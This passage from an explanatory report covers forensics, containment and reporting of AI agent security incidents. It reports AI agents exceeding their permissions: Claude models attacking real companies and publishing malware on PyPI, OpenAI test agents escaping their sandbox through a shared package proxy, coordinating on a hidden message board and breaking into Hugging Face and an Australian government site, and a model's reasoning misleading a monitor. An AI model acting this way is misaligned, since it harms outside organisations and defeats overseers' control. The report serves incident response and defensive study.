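Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. They could not tell from the public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as hostile and complied anyway. A developer might fix those two faults differently, and would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to choose the right fix.

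The framework covers what happens outside the agent less well. It lists tool errors and the output of executed code, but not the operating system's record of the processes that a command started.

### Finding the entry point in a program's code

Even a good activity log may not show which part of a program let the hostile material in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives the example of GPT-Researcher, a program that collects information on a question and writes a report. If a user complains that a report is wrong, the model may have made something up, or someone may have tampered with a web page or planted false information in the user's document collection.

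The program's log contains the task, the research plan, the web pages it visited and its requests to the model. From these, the analyst can rule out the first two causes, but can't find the false document or the line of code that loaded it. The code contains 1,895 function calls that could have brought in outside content. The analyst matches phrases in the log, such as "Starting research for", to the lines that print them, and excludes any code that couldn't have led to those lines. This removes only a fifth of the calls, and checking the remaining 1,518 by hand would take hours.

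The log describes the agent's activities, while the candidates are function calls with names like "load", which might read a web page or a stored document. Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to connect the two:

1. Origin traces where the result of each candidate call can travel as the program copies it from one variable to another.
2. The program's developers label the functions that deal directly with a source of information. A source is external if it is a user, a website or a language model, and internal if it is a document collection or the agent's memory.
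3. Fixed rules use these labels to sort the functions by their job: reading outside input, planning and acting, recalling stored information, or assembling prompts. Functions that fit none of these remain unclassified.
4. The analyst asks a question about those jobs, such as where stored information can enter a prompt and then influence an action. Origin returns the matching part of the program.
5. The analyst picks a likely start and end point from that part, and Origin lists the possible paths between them.

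For GPT-Researcher, the question in step 4 reduces the variables to consider from 7,284 to 2,213. Step 5 then returns four paths, which lead the analyst to the call that loads documents. If the log includes that call's arguments, the analyst can identify the poisoned file from them. If not, the developers at least know where to add a log entry.

Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight attacks against five applications, and it found the correct entry point every time. Five of the attacks took two queries each. The other three took four, because the attacker had planted the material in one session and it did harm in another. The first query left between 6% and 36% of the variables to consider. Even when given the correct entry point, three existing code-analysis tools succeeded in only one of 24 attempts to trace the attack from it.

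These results are promising, but they come from the researchers' own use of the tool, and the researchers did not time other analysts with and without it. Origin also depends on help from the developers, although only 2.4% to 8.9% of functions received a label. It sorted functions imperfectly, with precision and recall between 0.70 and 0.88, but still found the entry points.

Origin's main limit is that it covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues say that most existing applications work this way, but in agents like OpenClaw the model chooses each step. The code of such an agent contains every path the model could take, so it can't show which tool brought in the hostile material in a particular incident. One of the five applications, SWE-agent, lets the model choose tools in a loop, but Origin still worked because the attack entered before the loop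 and took effect after it. For most coding agents, an investigator needs a log of the tool calls the model made.

### Searching old records for a new pattern

Once investigators know what an attack looks like, they can search old records for earlier cases, which is called retrospective search. If the pattern is exact, such as a package version or a network address, an ordinary text search is enough. Searching for a kind of behaviour is harder, because the same behaviour can look different in every session.

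In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic began looking for similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs. In each, the instructions told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open:

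- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI.
- An internal research model could no longer reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

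Anthropic found all three within a day of starting the review. It had held the evidence since as early as April, but nobody had searched for this pattern. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report had not noticed the activity either.

The PyPI incident shows why an investigator may need transcripts from the attacker's side. Mythos 5 found instructions in a document for a fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, so it published malware under that name. The package ran on 15 systems before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to test them. One company's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that company's database. The company's own records might have shown the package running and the credentials being sent out, but not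 that an AI model had published the package to win an exercise.

The first review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on AI agents for the search and overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to end the test, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and the model eventually broke into another organisation's machine.

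Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It did so in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for harmful behaviour.

The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the search worked, but four cases are too few to estimate how many it might have missed. The first review failed because it did not cover all the relevant transcripts, so a company should list everywhere its agents' records are stored before it relies on a search that finds nothing. METR (2026) was suitably cautious when it reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised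 a fuller account later.

The written reasoning in a transcript can also mislead a model that reviews it. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the PyPI transcript, the system flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the case of the internal research model, however, the same system caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. A careful search would therefore include two reviews of each transcript, one with the reasoning and one without.

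Retrospective search can also start from a network alert. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents with open internet access when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff read the transcript and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. This gave them a pattern to search for in all 122 runs of the test, and they found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them.

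### Why a replay may not reproduce the session

A transcript shows what an agent did after reading something, but not whether it acted because of what it read. Investigators can test this by rerunning the session without that material. But a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so even an identical request can lead to a different action. The provider may also have updated the model since the incident, or someone may have edited a web page the agent had read.

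To come close to the original, an investigator needs:

- the exact versions of the model and the harness
- the model's settings, including the temperature, which controls how much its choices vary, and the random seed, the number from which the random choices start
- the full context of each request to the model, including tool descriptions and any shortened version of the conversation
- the result of each tool call, and the state of the files and tools at the time.

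The saved tool results also make the replay safer. If the investigator let the agent install left-date again, the script could steal another set of credentials, so it is better to give the model the saved result. This works only until the model makes a call it didn't make the first time. After that, someone has to simulate the results or run the calls in an isolated copy of the system. Anthropic had a Claude model simulate the results, and acknowledges that the simulation could not perfectly match the original environment.

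Anthropic's experiments with the internal research model show how much a replay can differ from the original run. In the original run, the model recognised a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped or scaled back in only 5.5% of the replays. At that rate, an investigator who ran 20 replays would have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing the model stop or scale back. The original transcript, rather than a replay, is therefore the evidence of what happened. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the new branches created by a debugging tool that restarts agents from saved points as alternative continuations, not the original history.

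Replays are more useful for testing causes. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, the model never stopped. This suggests evidence of a real company had contributed to the original decision to stop. An investigator could test a suspected prompt injection the same way by running 50 replays with the hostile text and 50 without it. If the agent misbehaves in 30 of the first group and none of the second, the text was almost certainly a cause. The restart point matters because the agent's earlier actions remain in the context and may influence what it does next.

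Asking the model is less reliable. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time under ordinary conditions and 27% when it was told that the answer would stay private. Anthropic also relied too much on the model's account at first, saying in July that the model had believed the internet was simulated. By September, it had shown each tool result from the incident separately to different copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and that the July claim had been too strong.

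### Working back through the left-date session

The investigator of the left-date session starts from the alert and works backward:

1. The install script opened the credentials file and then sent 3 kilobytes to 203.0.113.9.
2. The process tree links the script to the npm command that the harness ran in span c2.
3. The session trace links c2 to the model's first reply, which followed the developer's request to fix a failing test.
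4. The harness had saved the full text of the first request to the model. It includes the developer's message, the standing instructions and the list of tools, but not the name "left-date".

The name therefore first appeared in the model's reply. The training data might have included a genuine package called left-date that an attacker later took over, so the investigator checks the registry for the date of the first version. Suppose that version was published 19 days before the session, months after the model's release. The package could not have been in the training data, so the model probably made up the name, and an attacker had registered it.

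The company's package proxy provides further support. It recorded that another developer's agent had tried to install left-date six weeks before the session and failed because the package did not exist yet. Two agents had come up with the same name, so others may too.

The investigator then works forward from the theft. The cloud audit log shows that at 14:09 someone at an IP address the company doesn't recognise used the stolen key to list the company's stored files. The company had not paid for logs of individual file reads, so the investigator can't tell whether the attacker copied any.

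Finally, the investigator looks for the same attack on other machines. The proxy's log shows that two others downloaded left-date 1.0.3, and the gateway's log shows that one of them connected to 203.0.113.9. The other may have had a version of npm that blocked the script, or the script may have used a different address. That machine's process records could show whether the script ran.

Several of these conclusions depend on a single kind of record. In the table, the session trace includes the saved request to the model, and the system record means the operating system's log of processes and files. The other logs are available in both cases.

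| Conclusion | Without the session trace | Without the system record |
|---|---|---|
| The machine sent 3 kilobytes to 203.0.113.9 | Holds | Holds, from the gateway's log |
| The package's install script read the credentials and made the connection | Holds | **Fails** |
| The installation came from the agent | Holds, from the process tree | Holds |
| The settings allowed the command without a question | **Fails** | Holds |
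| The model probably made up the package's name | **Fails** | Holds |
| left-date was the entry point | Holds | **Fails**, and becomes a suspicion based on timing |
| Someone used the stolen key at 14:09 | Holds | Partly: the log shows the use, but not how the key was stolen |
| Two other machines downloaded the package | Holds | Holds, if the investigator already suspects left-date |

Without the session trace, the company could still remove the package and replace the credentials. But it would not know that its agents were inventing package names, or that a saved setting had let one of them install a package without asking first. Without the system record, the investigator would have to examine the package itself to learn what its script does.

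## Containing an incident and reporting it

The left-date script sent data to an outside address at 14:02:13, and someone used the stolen key at 14:09. A company that acted on the alert within seven minutes could have cancelled the key first. But a hurried response can destroy evidence by ending a program or wiping a machine.

### The order of response

| Step | Records that decide its scope | What goes wrong out of order |
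|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve volatile evidence, such as memory and open connections | Process tree | Ending the programs first erases anything that existed only in memory |
| 2. Stop the session and its child processes | Process tree, session trace | If the harness ends before anyone lists its children, a surviving script can lose its visible link to the session |
| 3. Isolate the machine from the network | Package proxy and gateway logs | Until then, an intruder can keep copying data or move to other machines |
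| 4. Revoke every credential the session could reach | File reads, harness log, cloud audit log | If removing the package comes first, the thief keeps working keys in the meantime |
| 5. Remove the package or tool | Lockfiles, proxy log, tool fingerprints | If nobody has kept a copy, investigators can't examine it |
| 6. Check the agent's settings and memory | File writes, project version history | Rebuilding first can copy a hostile setting onto the clean machine |
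| 7. Rebuild the machine | Time of the first hostile event | A backup made after that time may contain the malware |

The first two steps conflict, because a hostile program keeps running while someone copies its memory. Responders usually suspend the harness and all its descendants first, which stops them from acting but leaves their memory intact. They can then copy the memory and end the processes. The copy would be valuable in an attack like the 0DIN demonstration, where the hostile command came from a DNS entry and might never have been saved to disk. The left-date script had finished by 14:02:17, so a responder who arrived later would find little in memory and should move on quickly.

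While isolated, the machine should be able to reach only the log server and the security team's tools. Switching it off would also cut the connection but clear its memory. Two other machines downloaded left-date. The one that connected to 203.0.113.9 needs to be isolated immediately. The other should probably stay offline until its process records show whether the script ran.

It is safer to cancel every credential the session could have reached: keys that the developer's account could read, tokens in environment variables, and the credentials the harness held for MCP servers. Canceling only the key in the file that the script opened is enough only if the system's record of file reads is complete, which it often isn't. The company should also search the cloud audit log for new keys or accounts that the thief created, because canceling the first key wouldn't disable them. Some services exchange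 a key for temporary tokens, which can keep working after the key is canceled.

If someone is already using a stolen key, the company should revoke it without waiting for earlier steps to finish. One person can disable the key while another copies memory. It is still worth suspending the local processes first, which takes seconds, because some malware deletes files when it loses access. A new key on a machine where the malware is still active is likely to be stolen too, so the company should cancel the old keys early and install new ones only after the rebuild.

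Removing left-date from one laptop isn't enough if the shared project still lists it, because a colleague's next installation would bring it back. The company also has to block the version at its package proxy, save a copy for analysis, and then delete the proxy's stored copy.

The sixth step is the most specific to agents. Malware can survive in startup hooks, saved permission rules, installed skills, the list of MCP servers, or standing instructions such as AGENTS.md. It can also leave text in an agent's memory, the notes that some agents keep from one session to the next. A log of files written since 14:02:13 gives the responder a short list to check. If the provider stores the memory on its own servers, rebuilding the laptop won't change it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends a tamper-resistant record of changes to memory. A responder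 could use that record to restore the memory to its state before the session.

### Why stopping an agent differs from disabling an account

When an employee's account is compromised, the company can disable it and end its open sessions. An agent may be able to keep acting after that, because it often uses credentials issued by other services. For example, if a developer has connected an agent to GitHub, the agent's access token may keep working after the company disables the developer's login. Someone has to revoke the token at GitHub, and will only know to do so if the harness recorded which credentials the agent used.

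The agent may also have started other agents. A sub-agent on a remote machine can have its own copy of the task and its own credentials, so ending the original agent's session may not stop it. The process tree on the developer's laptop won't show the remote sub-agent, but a trace that records which agent started which can. Scheduled runs are easier to forget. If a job starts an agent every morning to update dependencies, stopping today's session won't stop tomorrow's, which will have the same settings and possibly the same hostile note in its memory.

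If each agent session has its own credential, a company can revoke a compromised session's credential without interrupting the others. Suppose instead that twelve sessions share one service account and one of them is compromised. Disabling the account interrupts eleven legitimate jobs, while leaving it active lets the compromised session continue. The company can find and suspend the compromised session's processes individually, but this takes longer and doesn't help if an attacker has already copied the shared credential.

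The harness, the operating system or the service that accepts the credential has to stop the agent. Telling the agent to stop is not a substitute for any of these measures, because the instruction is only more text for the model to read, and a model following hostile instructions may ignore it. In *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, makes the general point that the thing being contained shouldn't be responsible for containing itself.

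### When containment should be automatic

A person would have been too slow to stop the left-date theft, and could have disabled the key before 14:09 only by reading the alert almost immediately. This is the argument for letting software respond. ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification on controlling AI systems, allows this. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that it requires the controller to be outside the system it controls, but doesn't assume that the controller is human.

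The argument against pausing an agent on an alert is the number of false alerts. If the sequence rule is wrong three times a day and each mistaken pause delays a developer by ten minutes, the company loses half an hour a day, a small loss compared with a stolen cloud key. With the action detector's 200 or so false alerts a day, it would lose about 33 hours a day.

The harm from a false alert also depends on how the software responds. If the software suspends a session, the developer can resume it, but if it cancels a key that a live online shop also uses, the shop can go offline. Automatic responses should therefore be easy to reverse and affect as little as possible, such as suspending one session, disconnecting one laptop or disabling a key without deleting it. Decisions to delete files or wipe machines can wait for a person.

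Even a pause can do harm if an agent is halfway through changing a database. For such agents, the harness could refuse new tool calls but let the current one finish. An attacker might also trigger containment deliberately, for instance by sending a message that leads many agents to open a decoy credential, which would stop them all. A company could require human approval once the software has paused a certain number of sessions, but this would slow the response to a real attack on many agents. Work on a developer's laptop can usually wait a few minutes, so it seems better to accept some unnecessary pauses there and keep the approval requirement for agents that run live services.

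### What an incident report should contain

Once the company has contained the attack, it may need to report it to a regulator, a supplier or other possible victims. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what such a report needs when the agent's own security has failed. Their main argument is that an agent incident is a trajectory, a series of reasoning steps, tool calls and uses of memory that can each look harmless alone. Describing a harmful chatbot answer, by contrast, may need only the question and the reply. An agent also chooses its combination of tools while it runs, so the conditions that caused the incident may never have existed in testing.

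They want the report to describe both the autonomy the designers intended the agent to have and the autonomy it had during the incident, because the two can differ greatly. An agent may be set up to ask before running commands, while the developer approves everything without reading it. Another may have permission to work alone all day but have stopped for approval just before the harmful step. In both cases, a report that described only the design would lead readers to the wrong fix.

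The table applies some of their proposed elements to the left-date session, with a few invented details.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trajectory | 14:02:05, request to fix a test; 14:02:09, agent runs the installation; 14:02:13, script reads credentials and connects to 203.0.113.9; 14:09, someone uses the key from an unknown address |
| Origin of outside data | left-date 1.0.3, from npm; the name first appears in the model's reply |
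| Autonomy by design | npm commands allowed without a question; other commands need approval |
| Autonomy in effect | Installation ran without a question; nobody reviewed it before the alert |
| Tools available | Shell, file editor, one MCP server |
| Tools used | Shell, once |
| Identity and delegation | Developer's account, at the developer's request; no sub-agents |
| Changes to memory | None recorded |

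Pustozerova and colleagues ask for more information than the framework by Ezell and colleagues, which mainly concerns incidents without an attacker. They add memory reads and writes, which could reveal tampering, and the chain of delegation, which could show where a breach began. They also ask for messages between agents, because components that each work correctly can still cause an incident together.

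Their full list includes every message, all the model's reasoning and the authentication tokens the agent used. If identifiers replace the tokens, keeping all of this as evidence is reasonable, but sending it all out would still be reckless. Ezell and colleagues separate the contents of a report from the material that developers and deployers keep for investigators who ask for it. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar division, with different levels of detail for the public, for reproducing the incident and for courts.

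This division matters because attackers can exploit the reporting system. An attacker could target a company mainly to make it disclose confidential information in its report, or design an attack to avoid anything the report form covers. To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues prefer standard categories to narrative text, but this preference is hard to reconcile with their argument for trajectories. A public form that lists only "malicious package, credentials stolen" protects the developer but omits the sequence of events that another company could learn from. The proposal is also based on expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether investigators reach better conclusions with reports of this kind.

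### When the law requires a report

Whether the law requires an incident to be reported mostly depends on the harm it caused or the data it exposed, so an agent can be thoroughly compromised without anyone being legally required to report it.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | To whom, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Usually a national authority, within 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
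| California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | A data protection authority, within 72 hours |

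According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to keep logs. A provider could therefore have to report a serious incident before the law requires it to keep the records that would explain it. They also point out that the duty to report depends on whether harm occurs. If an attacker takes over a high-risk agent but causes none of the listed harms, the provider doesn't have to report it under this article.

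Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which supervises those models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this in its ninth commitment. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it the most detailed EU guidance on reporting incidents. According to the code, a company has to collect some of the information in advance because it can't reconstruct everything afterwards.

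SB 53 sets a high threshold for what counts as a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a website without causing physical harm would usually not qualify.

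The company in the left-date case probably has no duty under either AI law, because it uses an ordinary coding agent and doesn't develop models. The GDPR is more likely to apply. The thief may have copied some of the company's stored files. If those files contain customers' details, the company may have only 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the authority. A cautious company would send a first notice and add details later, which the GDPR allows.

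Companies can report too little because they fear exposing trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that AI regulators learn from European aviation, which combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and generally avoids punishing the people who report.

### The Medicare portal: recorded in June, reported in September

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released. OpenAI had asked the agent, which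 was internal and lacked the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the Medicare site.

The agent found a way to make the server run its commands without a password. According to OpenAI's later email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials.

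| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

OpenAI had records of the breach for up to 54 days before noticing it. It found the breach only when it began reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face intrusion. Better monitoring could have shortened this delay, and OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

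The next 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI knew about the breach and Services Australia did not. As Smalley and Greig report, OpenAI said it had waited so it could investigate and give the government a full account. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even if the agent had done no lasting damage, the delay mattered because the server still had a flaw that let an outsider run instructions without a password, and someone else could have found it. A short warning in August would have been enough for Services Australia to start fixing the flaw.

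OpenAI then sent its notice to an email address meant for tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours until a daily check. Services Australia began validating the flaw after the weekend. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise a new kind of incident.

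In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. The harm-based rules in the EU and California would probably not have required OpenAI to report a breach like this one, and reports under those rules go to regulators rather than to the owner of the affected system. A deadline for telling a regulator would therefore not by itself have ensured that Services Australia was warned.

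The Australian review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty on AI companies to report hacks. The new law will need to specify whether companies must report failed attempts. OpenAI decided that the agent's activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare didn't meet its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access", but Information Age describes it as an unsuccessful attempt to reach non-public data. A duty to report only successful hacks would not cover this activity, but the review's broader proposal could, because it includes "misaligned behaviour".

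## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: what the records showed and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies had logs, automatic alerts and security staff, and both later published detailed accounts, so the case is good evidence of how monitoring works in practice. OpenAI's staff had investigated the agents' misuse of its package proxy on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue.

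### How the package proxy became a way out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability.

The agents had no direct internet access and could install packages only through Artifactory, OpenAI's package proxy, which did have access. Many agents used the same credential for it. In May, agents that OpenAI was training found ways to make Artifactory contact other addresses for them. They also found they could store text in it and began using it as a message board. The ExploitGym agents later did the same.

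Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for such tricks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the case a failure of security operations rather than evidence about AI capability. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but let them all reach a shared component with network access. This criticism of the design seems right, although the agents also found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory within a few weeks. It does not explain why staff who had seen the agents misuse the proxy did not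 permanently close that route.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

| Date | What was visible | Who knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call responders | They advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An Artifactory outage, an unauthorised user and plugins that could run commands | Incident responders | They took Artifactory offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |
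| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an attack by unidentified AI agents | The public | OpenAI asked the next day whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | Unusual identity requests from accounts linked to Artifactory | Incident responders | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service | Both companies' responders | They linked the two investigations, and OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely |

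#### The port sweep of 27 June

A port sweep tries many machines on a network to see which services answer, and intruders often begin with one. OpenAI's monitoring tool detected the sweep, and the responders correctly identified its source. But agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before the sweep, and on 29 June they began running their own commands inside it. OpenAI mentions no one discovering the administrator access until 5 July.

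OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have expected a hacking test to produce scans and attacks, so the alert seemed harmless once they found its source. But the agents were supposed to attack only their assigned targets, not the network around them.

An earlier warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whether that team told anyone else.

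#### The outage of 5 July

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and the responders found the compromise while restoring the service. They preserved the service's storage, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new jobs. On 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

The repair held for less than two days. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed, but an agent succeeded just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July. The responders had fixed specific flaws in Artifactory, then restarted the same kind of test with some of the same impossible tasks and another shared copy of Artifactory.

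OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its importance at the time. The on-call staff had known about it since 27 June. If the leaders had known this, they might have recognised a group of agents helping one another escape, and delayed the restart.

#### The days without an alert

Between 8 and 13 July, the agents reached the internet, stole credentials and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's published timeline lists no alert for those days. One detectable event came on 9 July, when OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got around the controls through Artifactory.

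Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July didn't reveal the connection either. The company said it did not know which model had driven the attack, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Many other groups could have carried out an attack with AI agents, so the link was less obvious then than it looks now.

#### The alert of 19 July

The alert that finally led responders to stop the agents concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine running Artifactory.

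On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials that responders had found in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also said its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents kept files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned only through this routine request that it was responsible. Without the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the discovery could have taken much longer.

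### How Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the attack

The agents entered through Hugging Face's system for processing datasets. They uploaded malicious datasets that made the company's servers return private files and, later, run commands. The servers returned the first private files at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on Monday 13 July.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security alerts to separate real signals from noise, and correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools, including the SIEM, produced signals, but the alerts were rated too low in severity and nobody put them together while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but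 came late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, though OpenAI doesn't say whether this mattered.

The attack was hard to recognise partly because most of it failed. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's conclusion that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. The agents also passed commands and stolen data through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face itself, so a network gateway that checks for suspicious addresses would have had little to flag.

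#### Matching logs from two sides

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) set out the reconstruction two weeks after the attack. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's summary of the method:

1. The agents had taken over a sandbox that belonged to a customer of another company and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from it.
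2. They worked out which shell commands the agents had run there, and matched these with Hugging Face's own logs.
3. The agents had split up and encrypted much of their data. With the help of a language model, the staff decoded most of it.
4. They grouped about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters, covering the period from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

According to noze, a simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the staff found after decoding the data. A company that cancelled only the credentials found by text search would have left the other three-quarters working.

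The reconstruction is probably incomplete, because it contains only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. OpenAI's records show that the agents used other routes too. The two companies' times also differ. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives 04:01 on 9 July for the first recovered command with full administrator rights on the outside sandbox, while OpenAI's timeline first confirms such access at 11:34. The earlier time is probably more accurate, because Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself.

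The matched logs helped Hugging Face limit its estimate of the damage. The company concluded that the agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. Records of network traffic ruled out bulk copying of an internal database that the agents had read. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the report, as saying that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. If the logs had recorded only the names of the operations, investigators could have concluded that the agents had tried to destroy the company's systems.

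#### Hosted models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, which noze names as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands and the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from going to another company.

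Hugging Face says this did in hours what would usually take days, and advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident, which is sensible for any team that can afford the hardware. But Hugging Face doesn't give an error rate for the analysis, and a model can invent a convincing link between two events. An article from SANS, which trains security staff, argues that rebuilding machines from known clean copies is better than reconstructing an attack path that a model may have hallucinated. Hugging Face also rebuilt its compromised machines, but rebuilding doesn't identify the stolen credentials, so a victim still needs to reconstruct some of the attack.

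### What the outside investigators could establish

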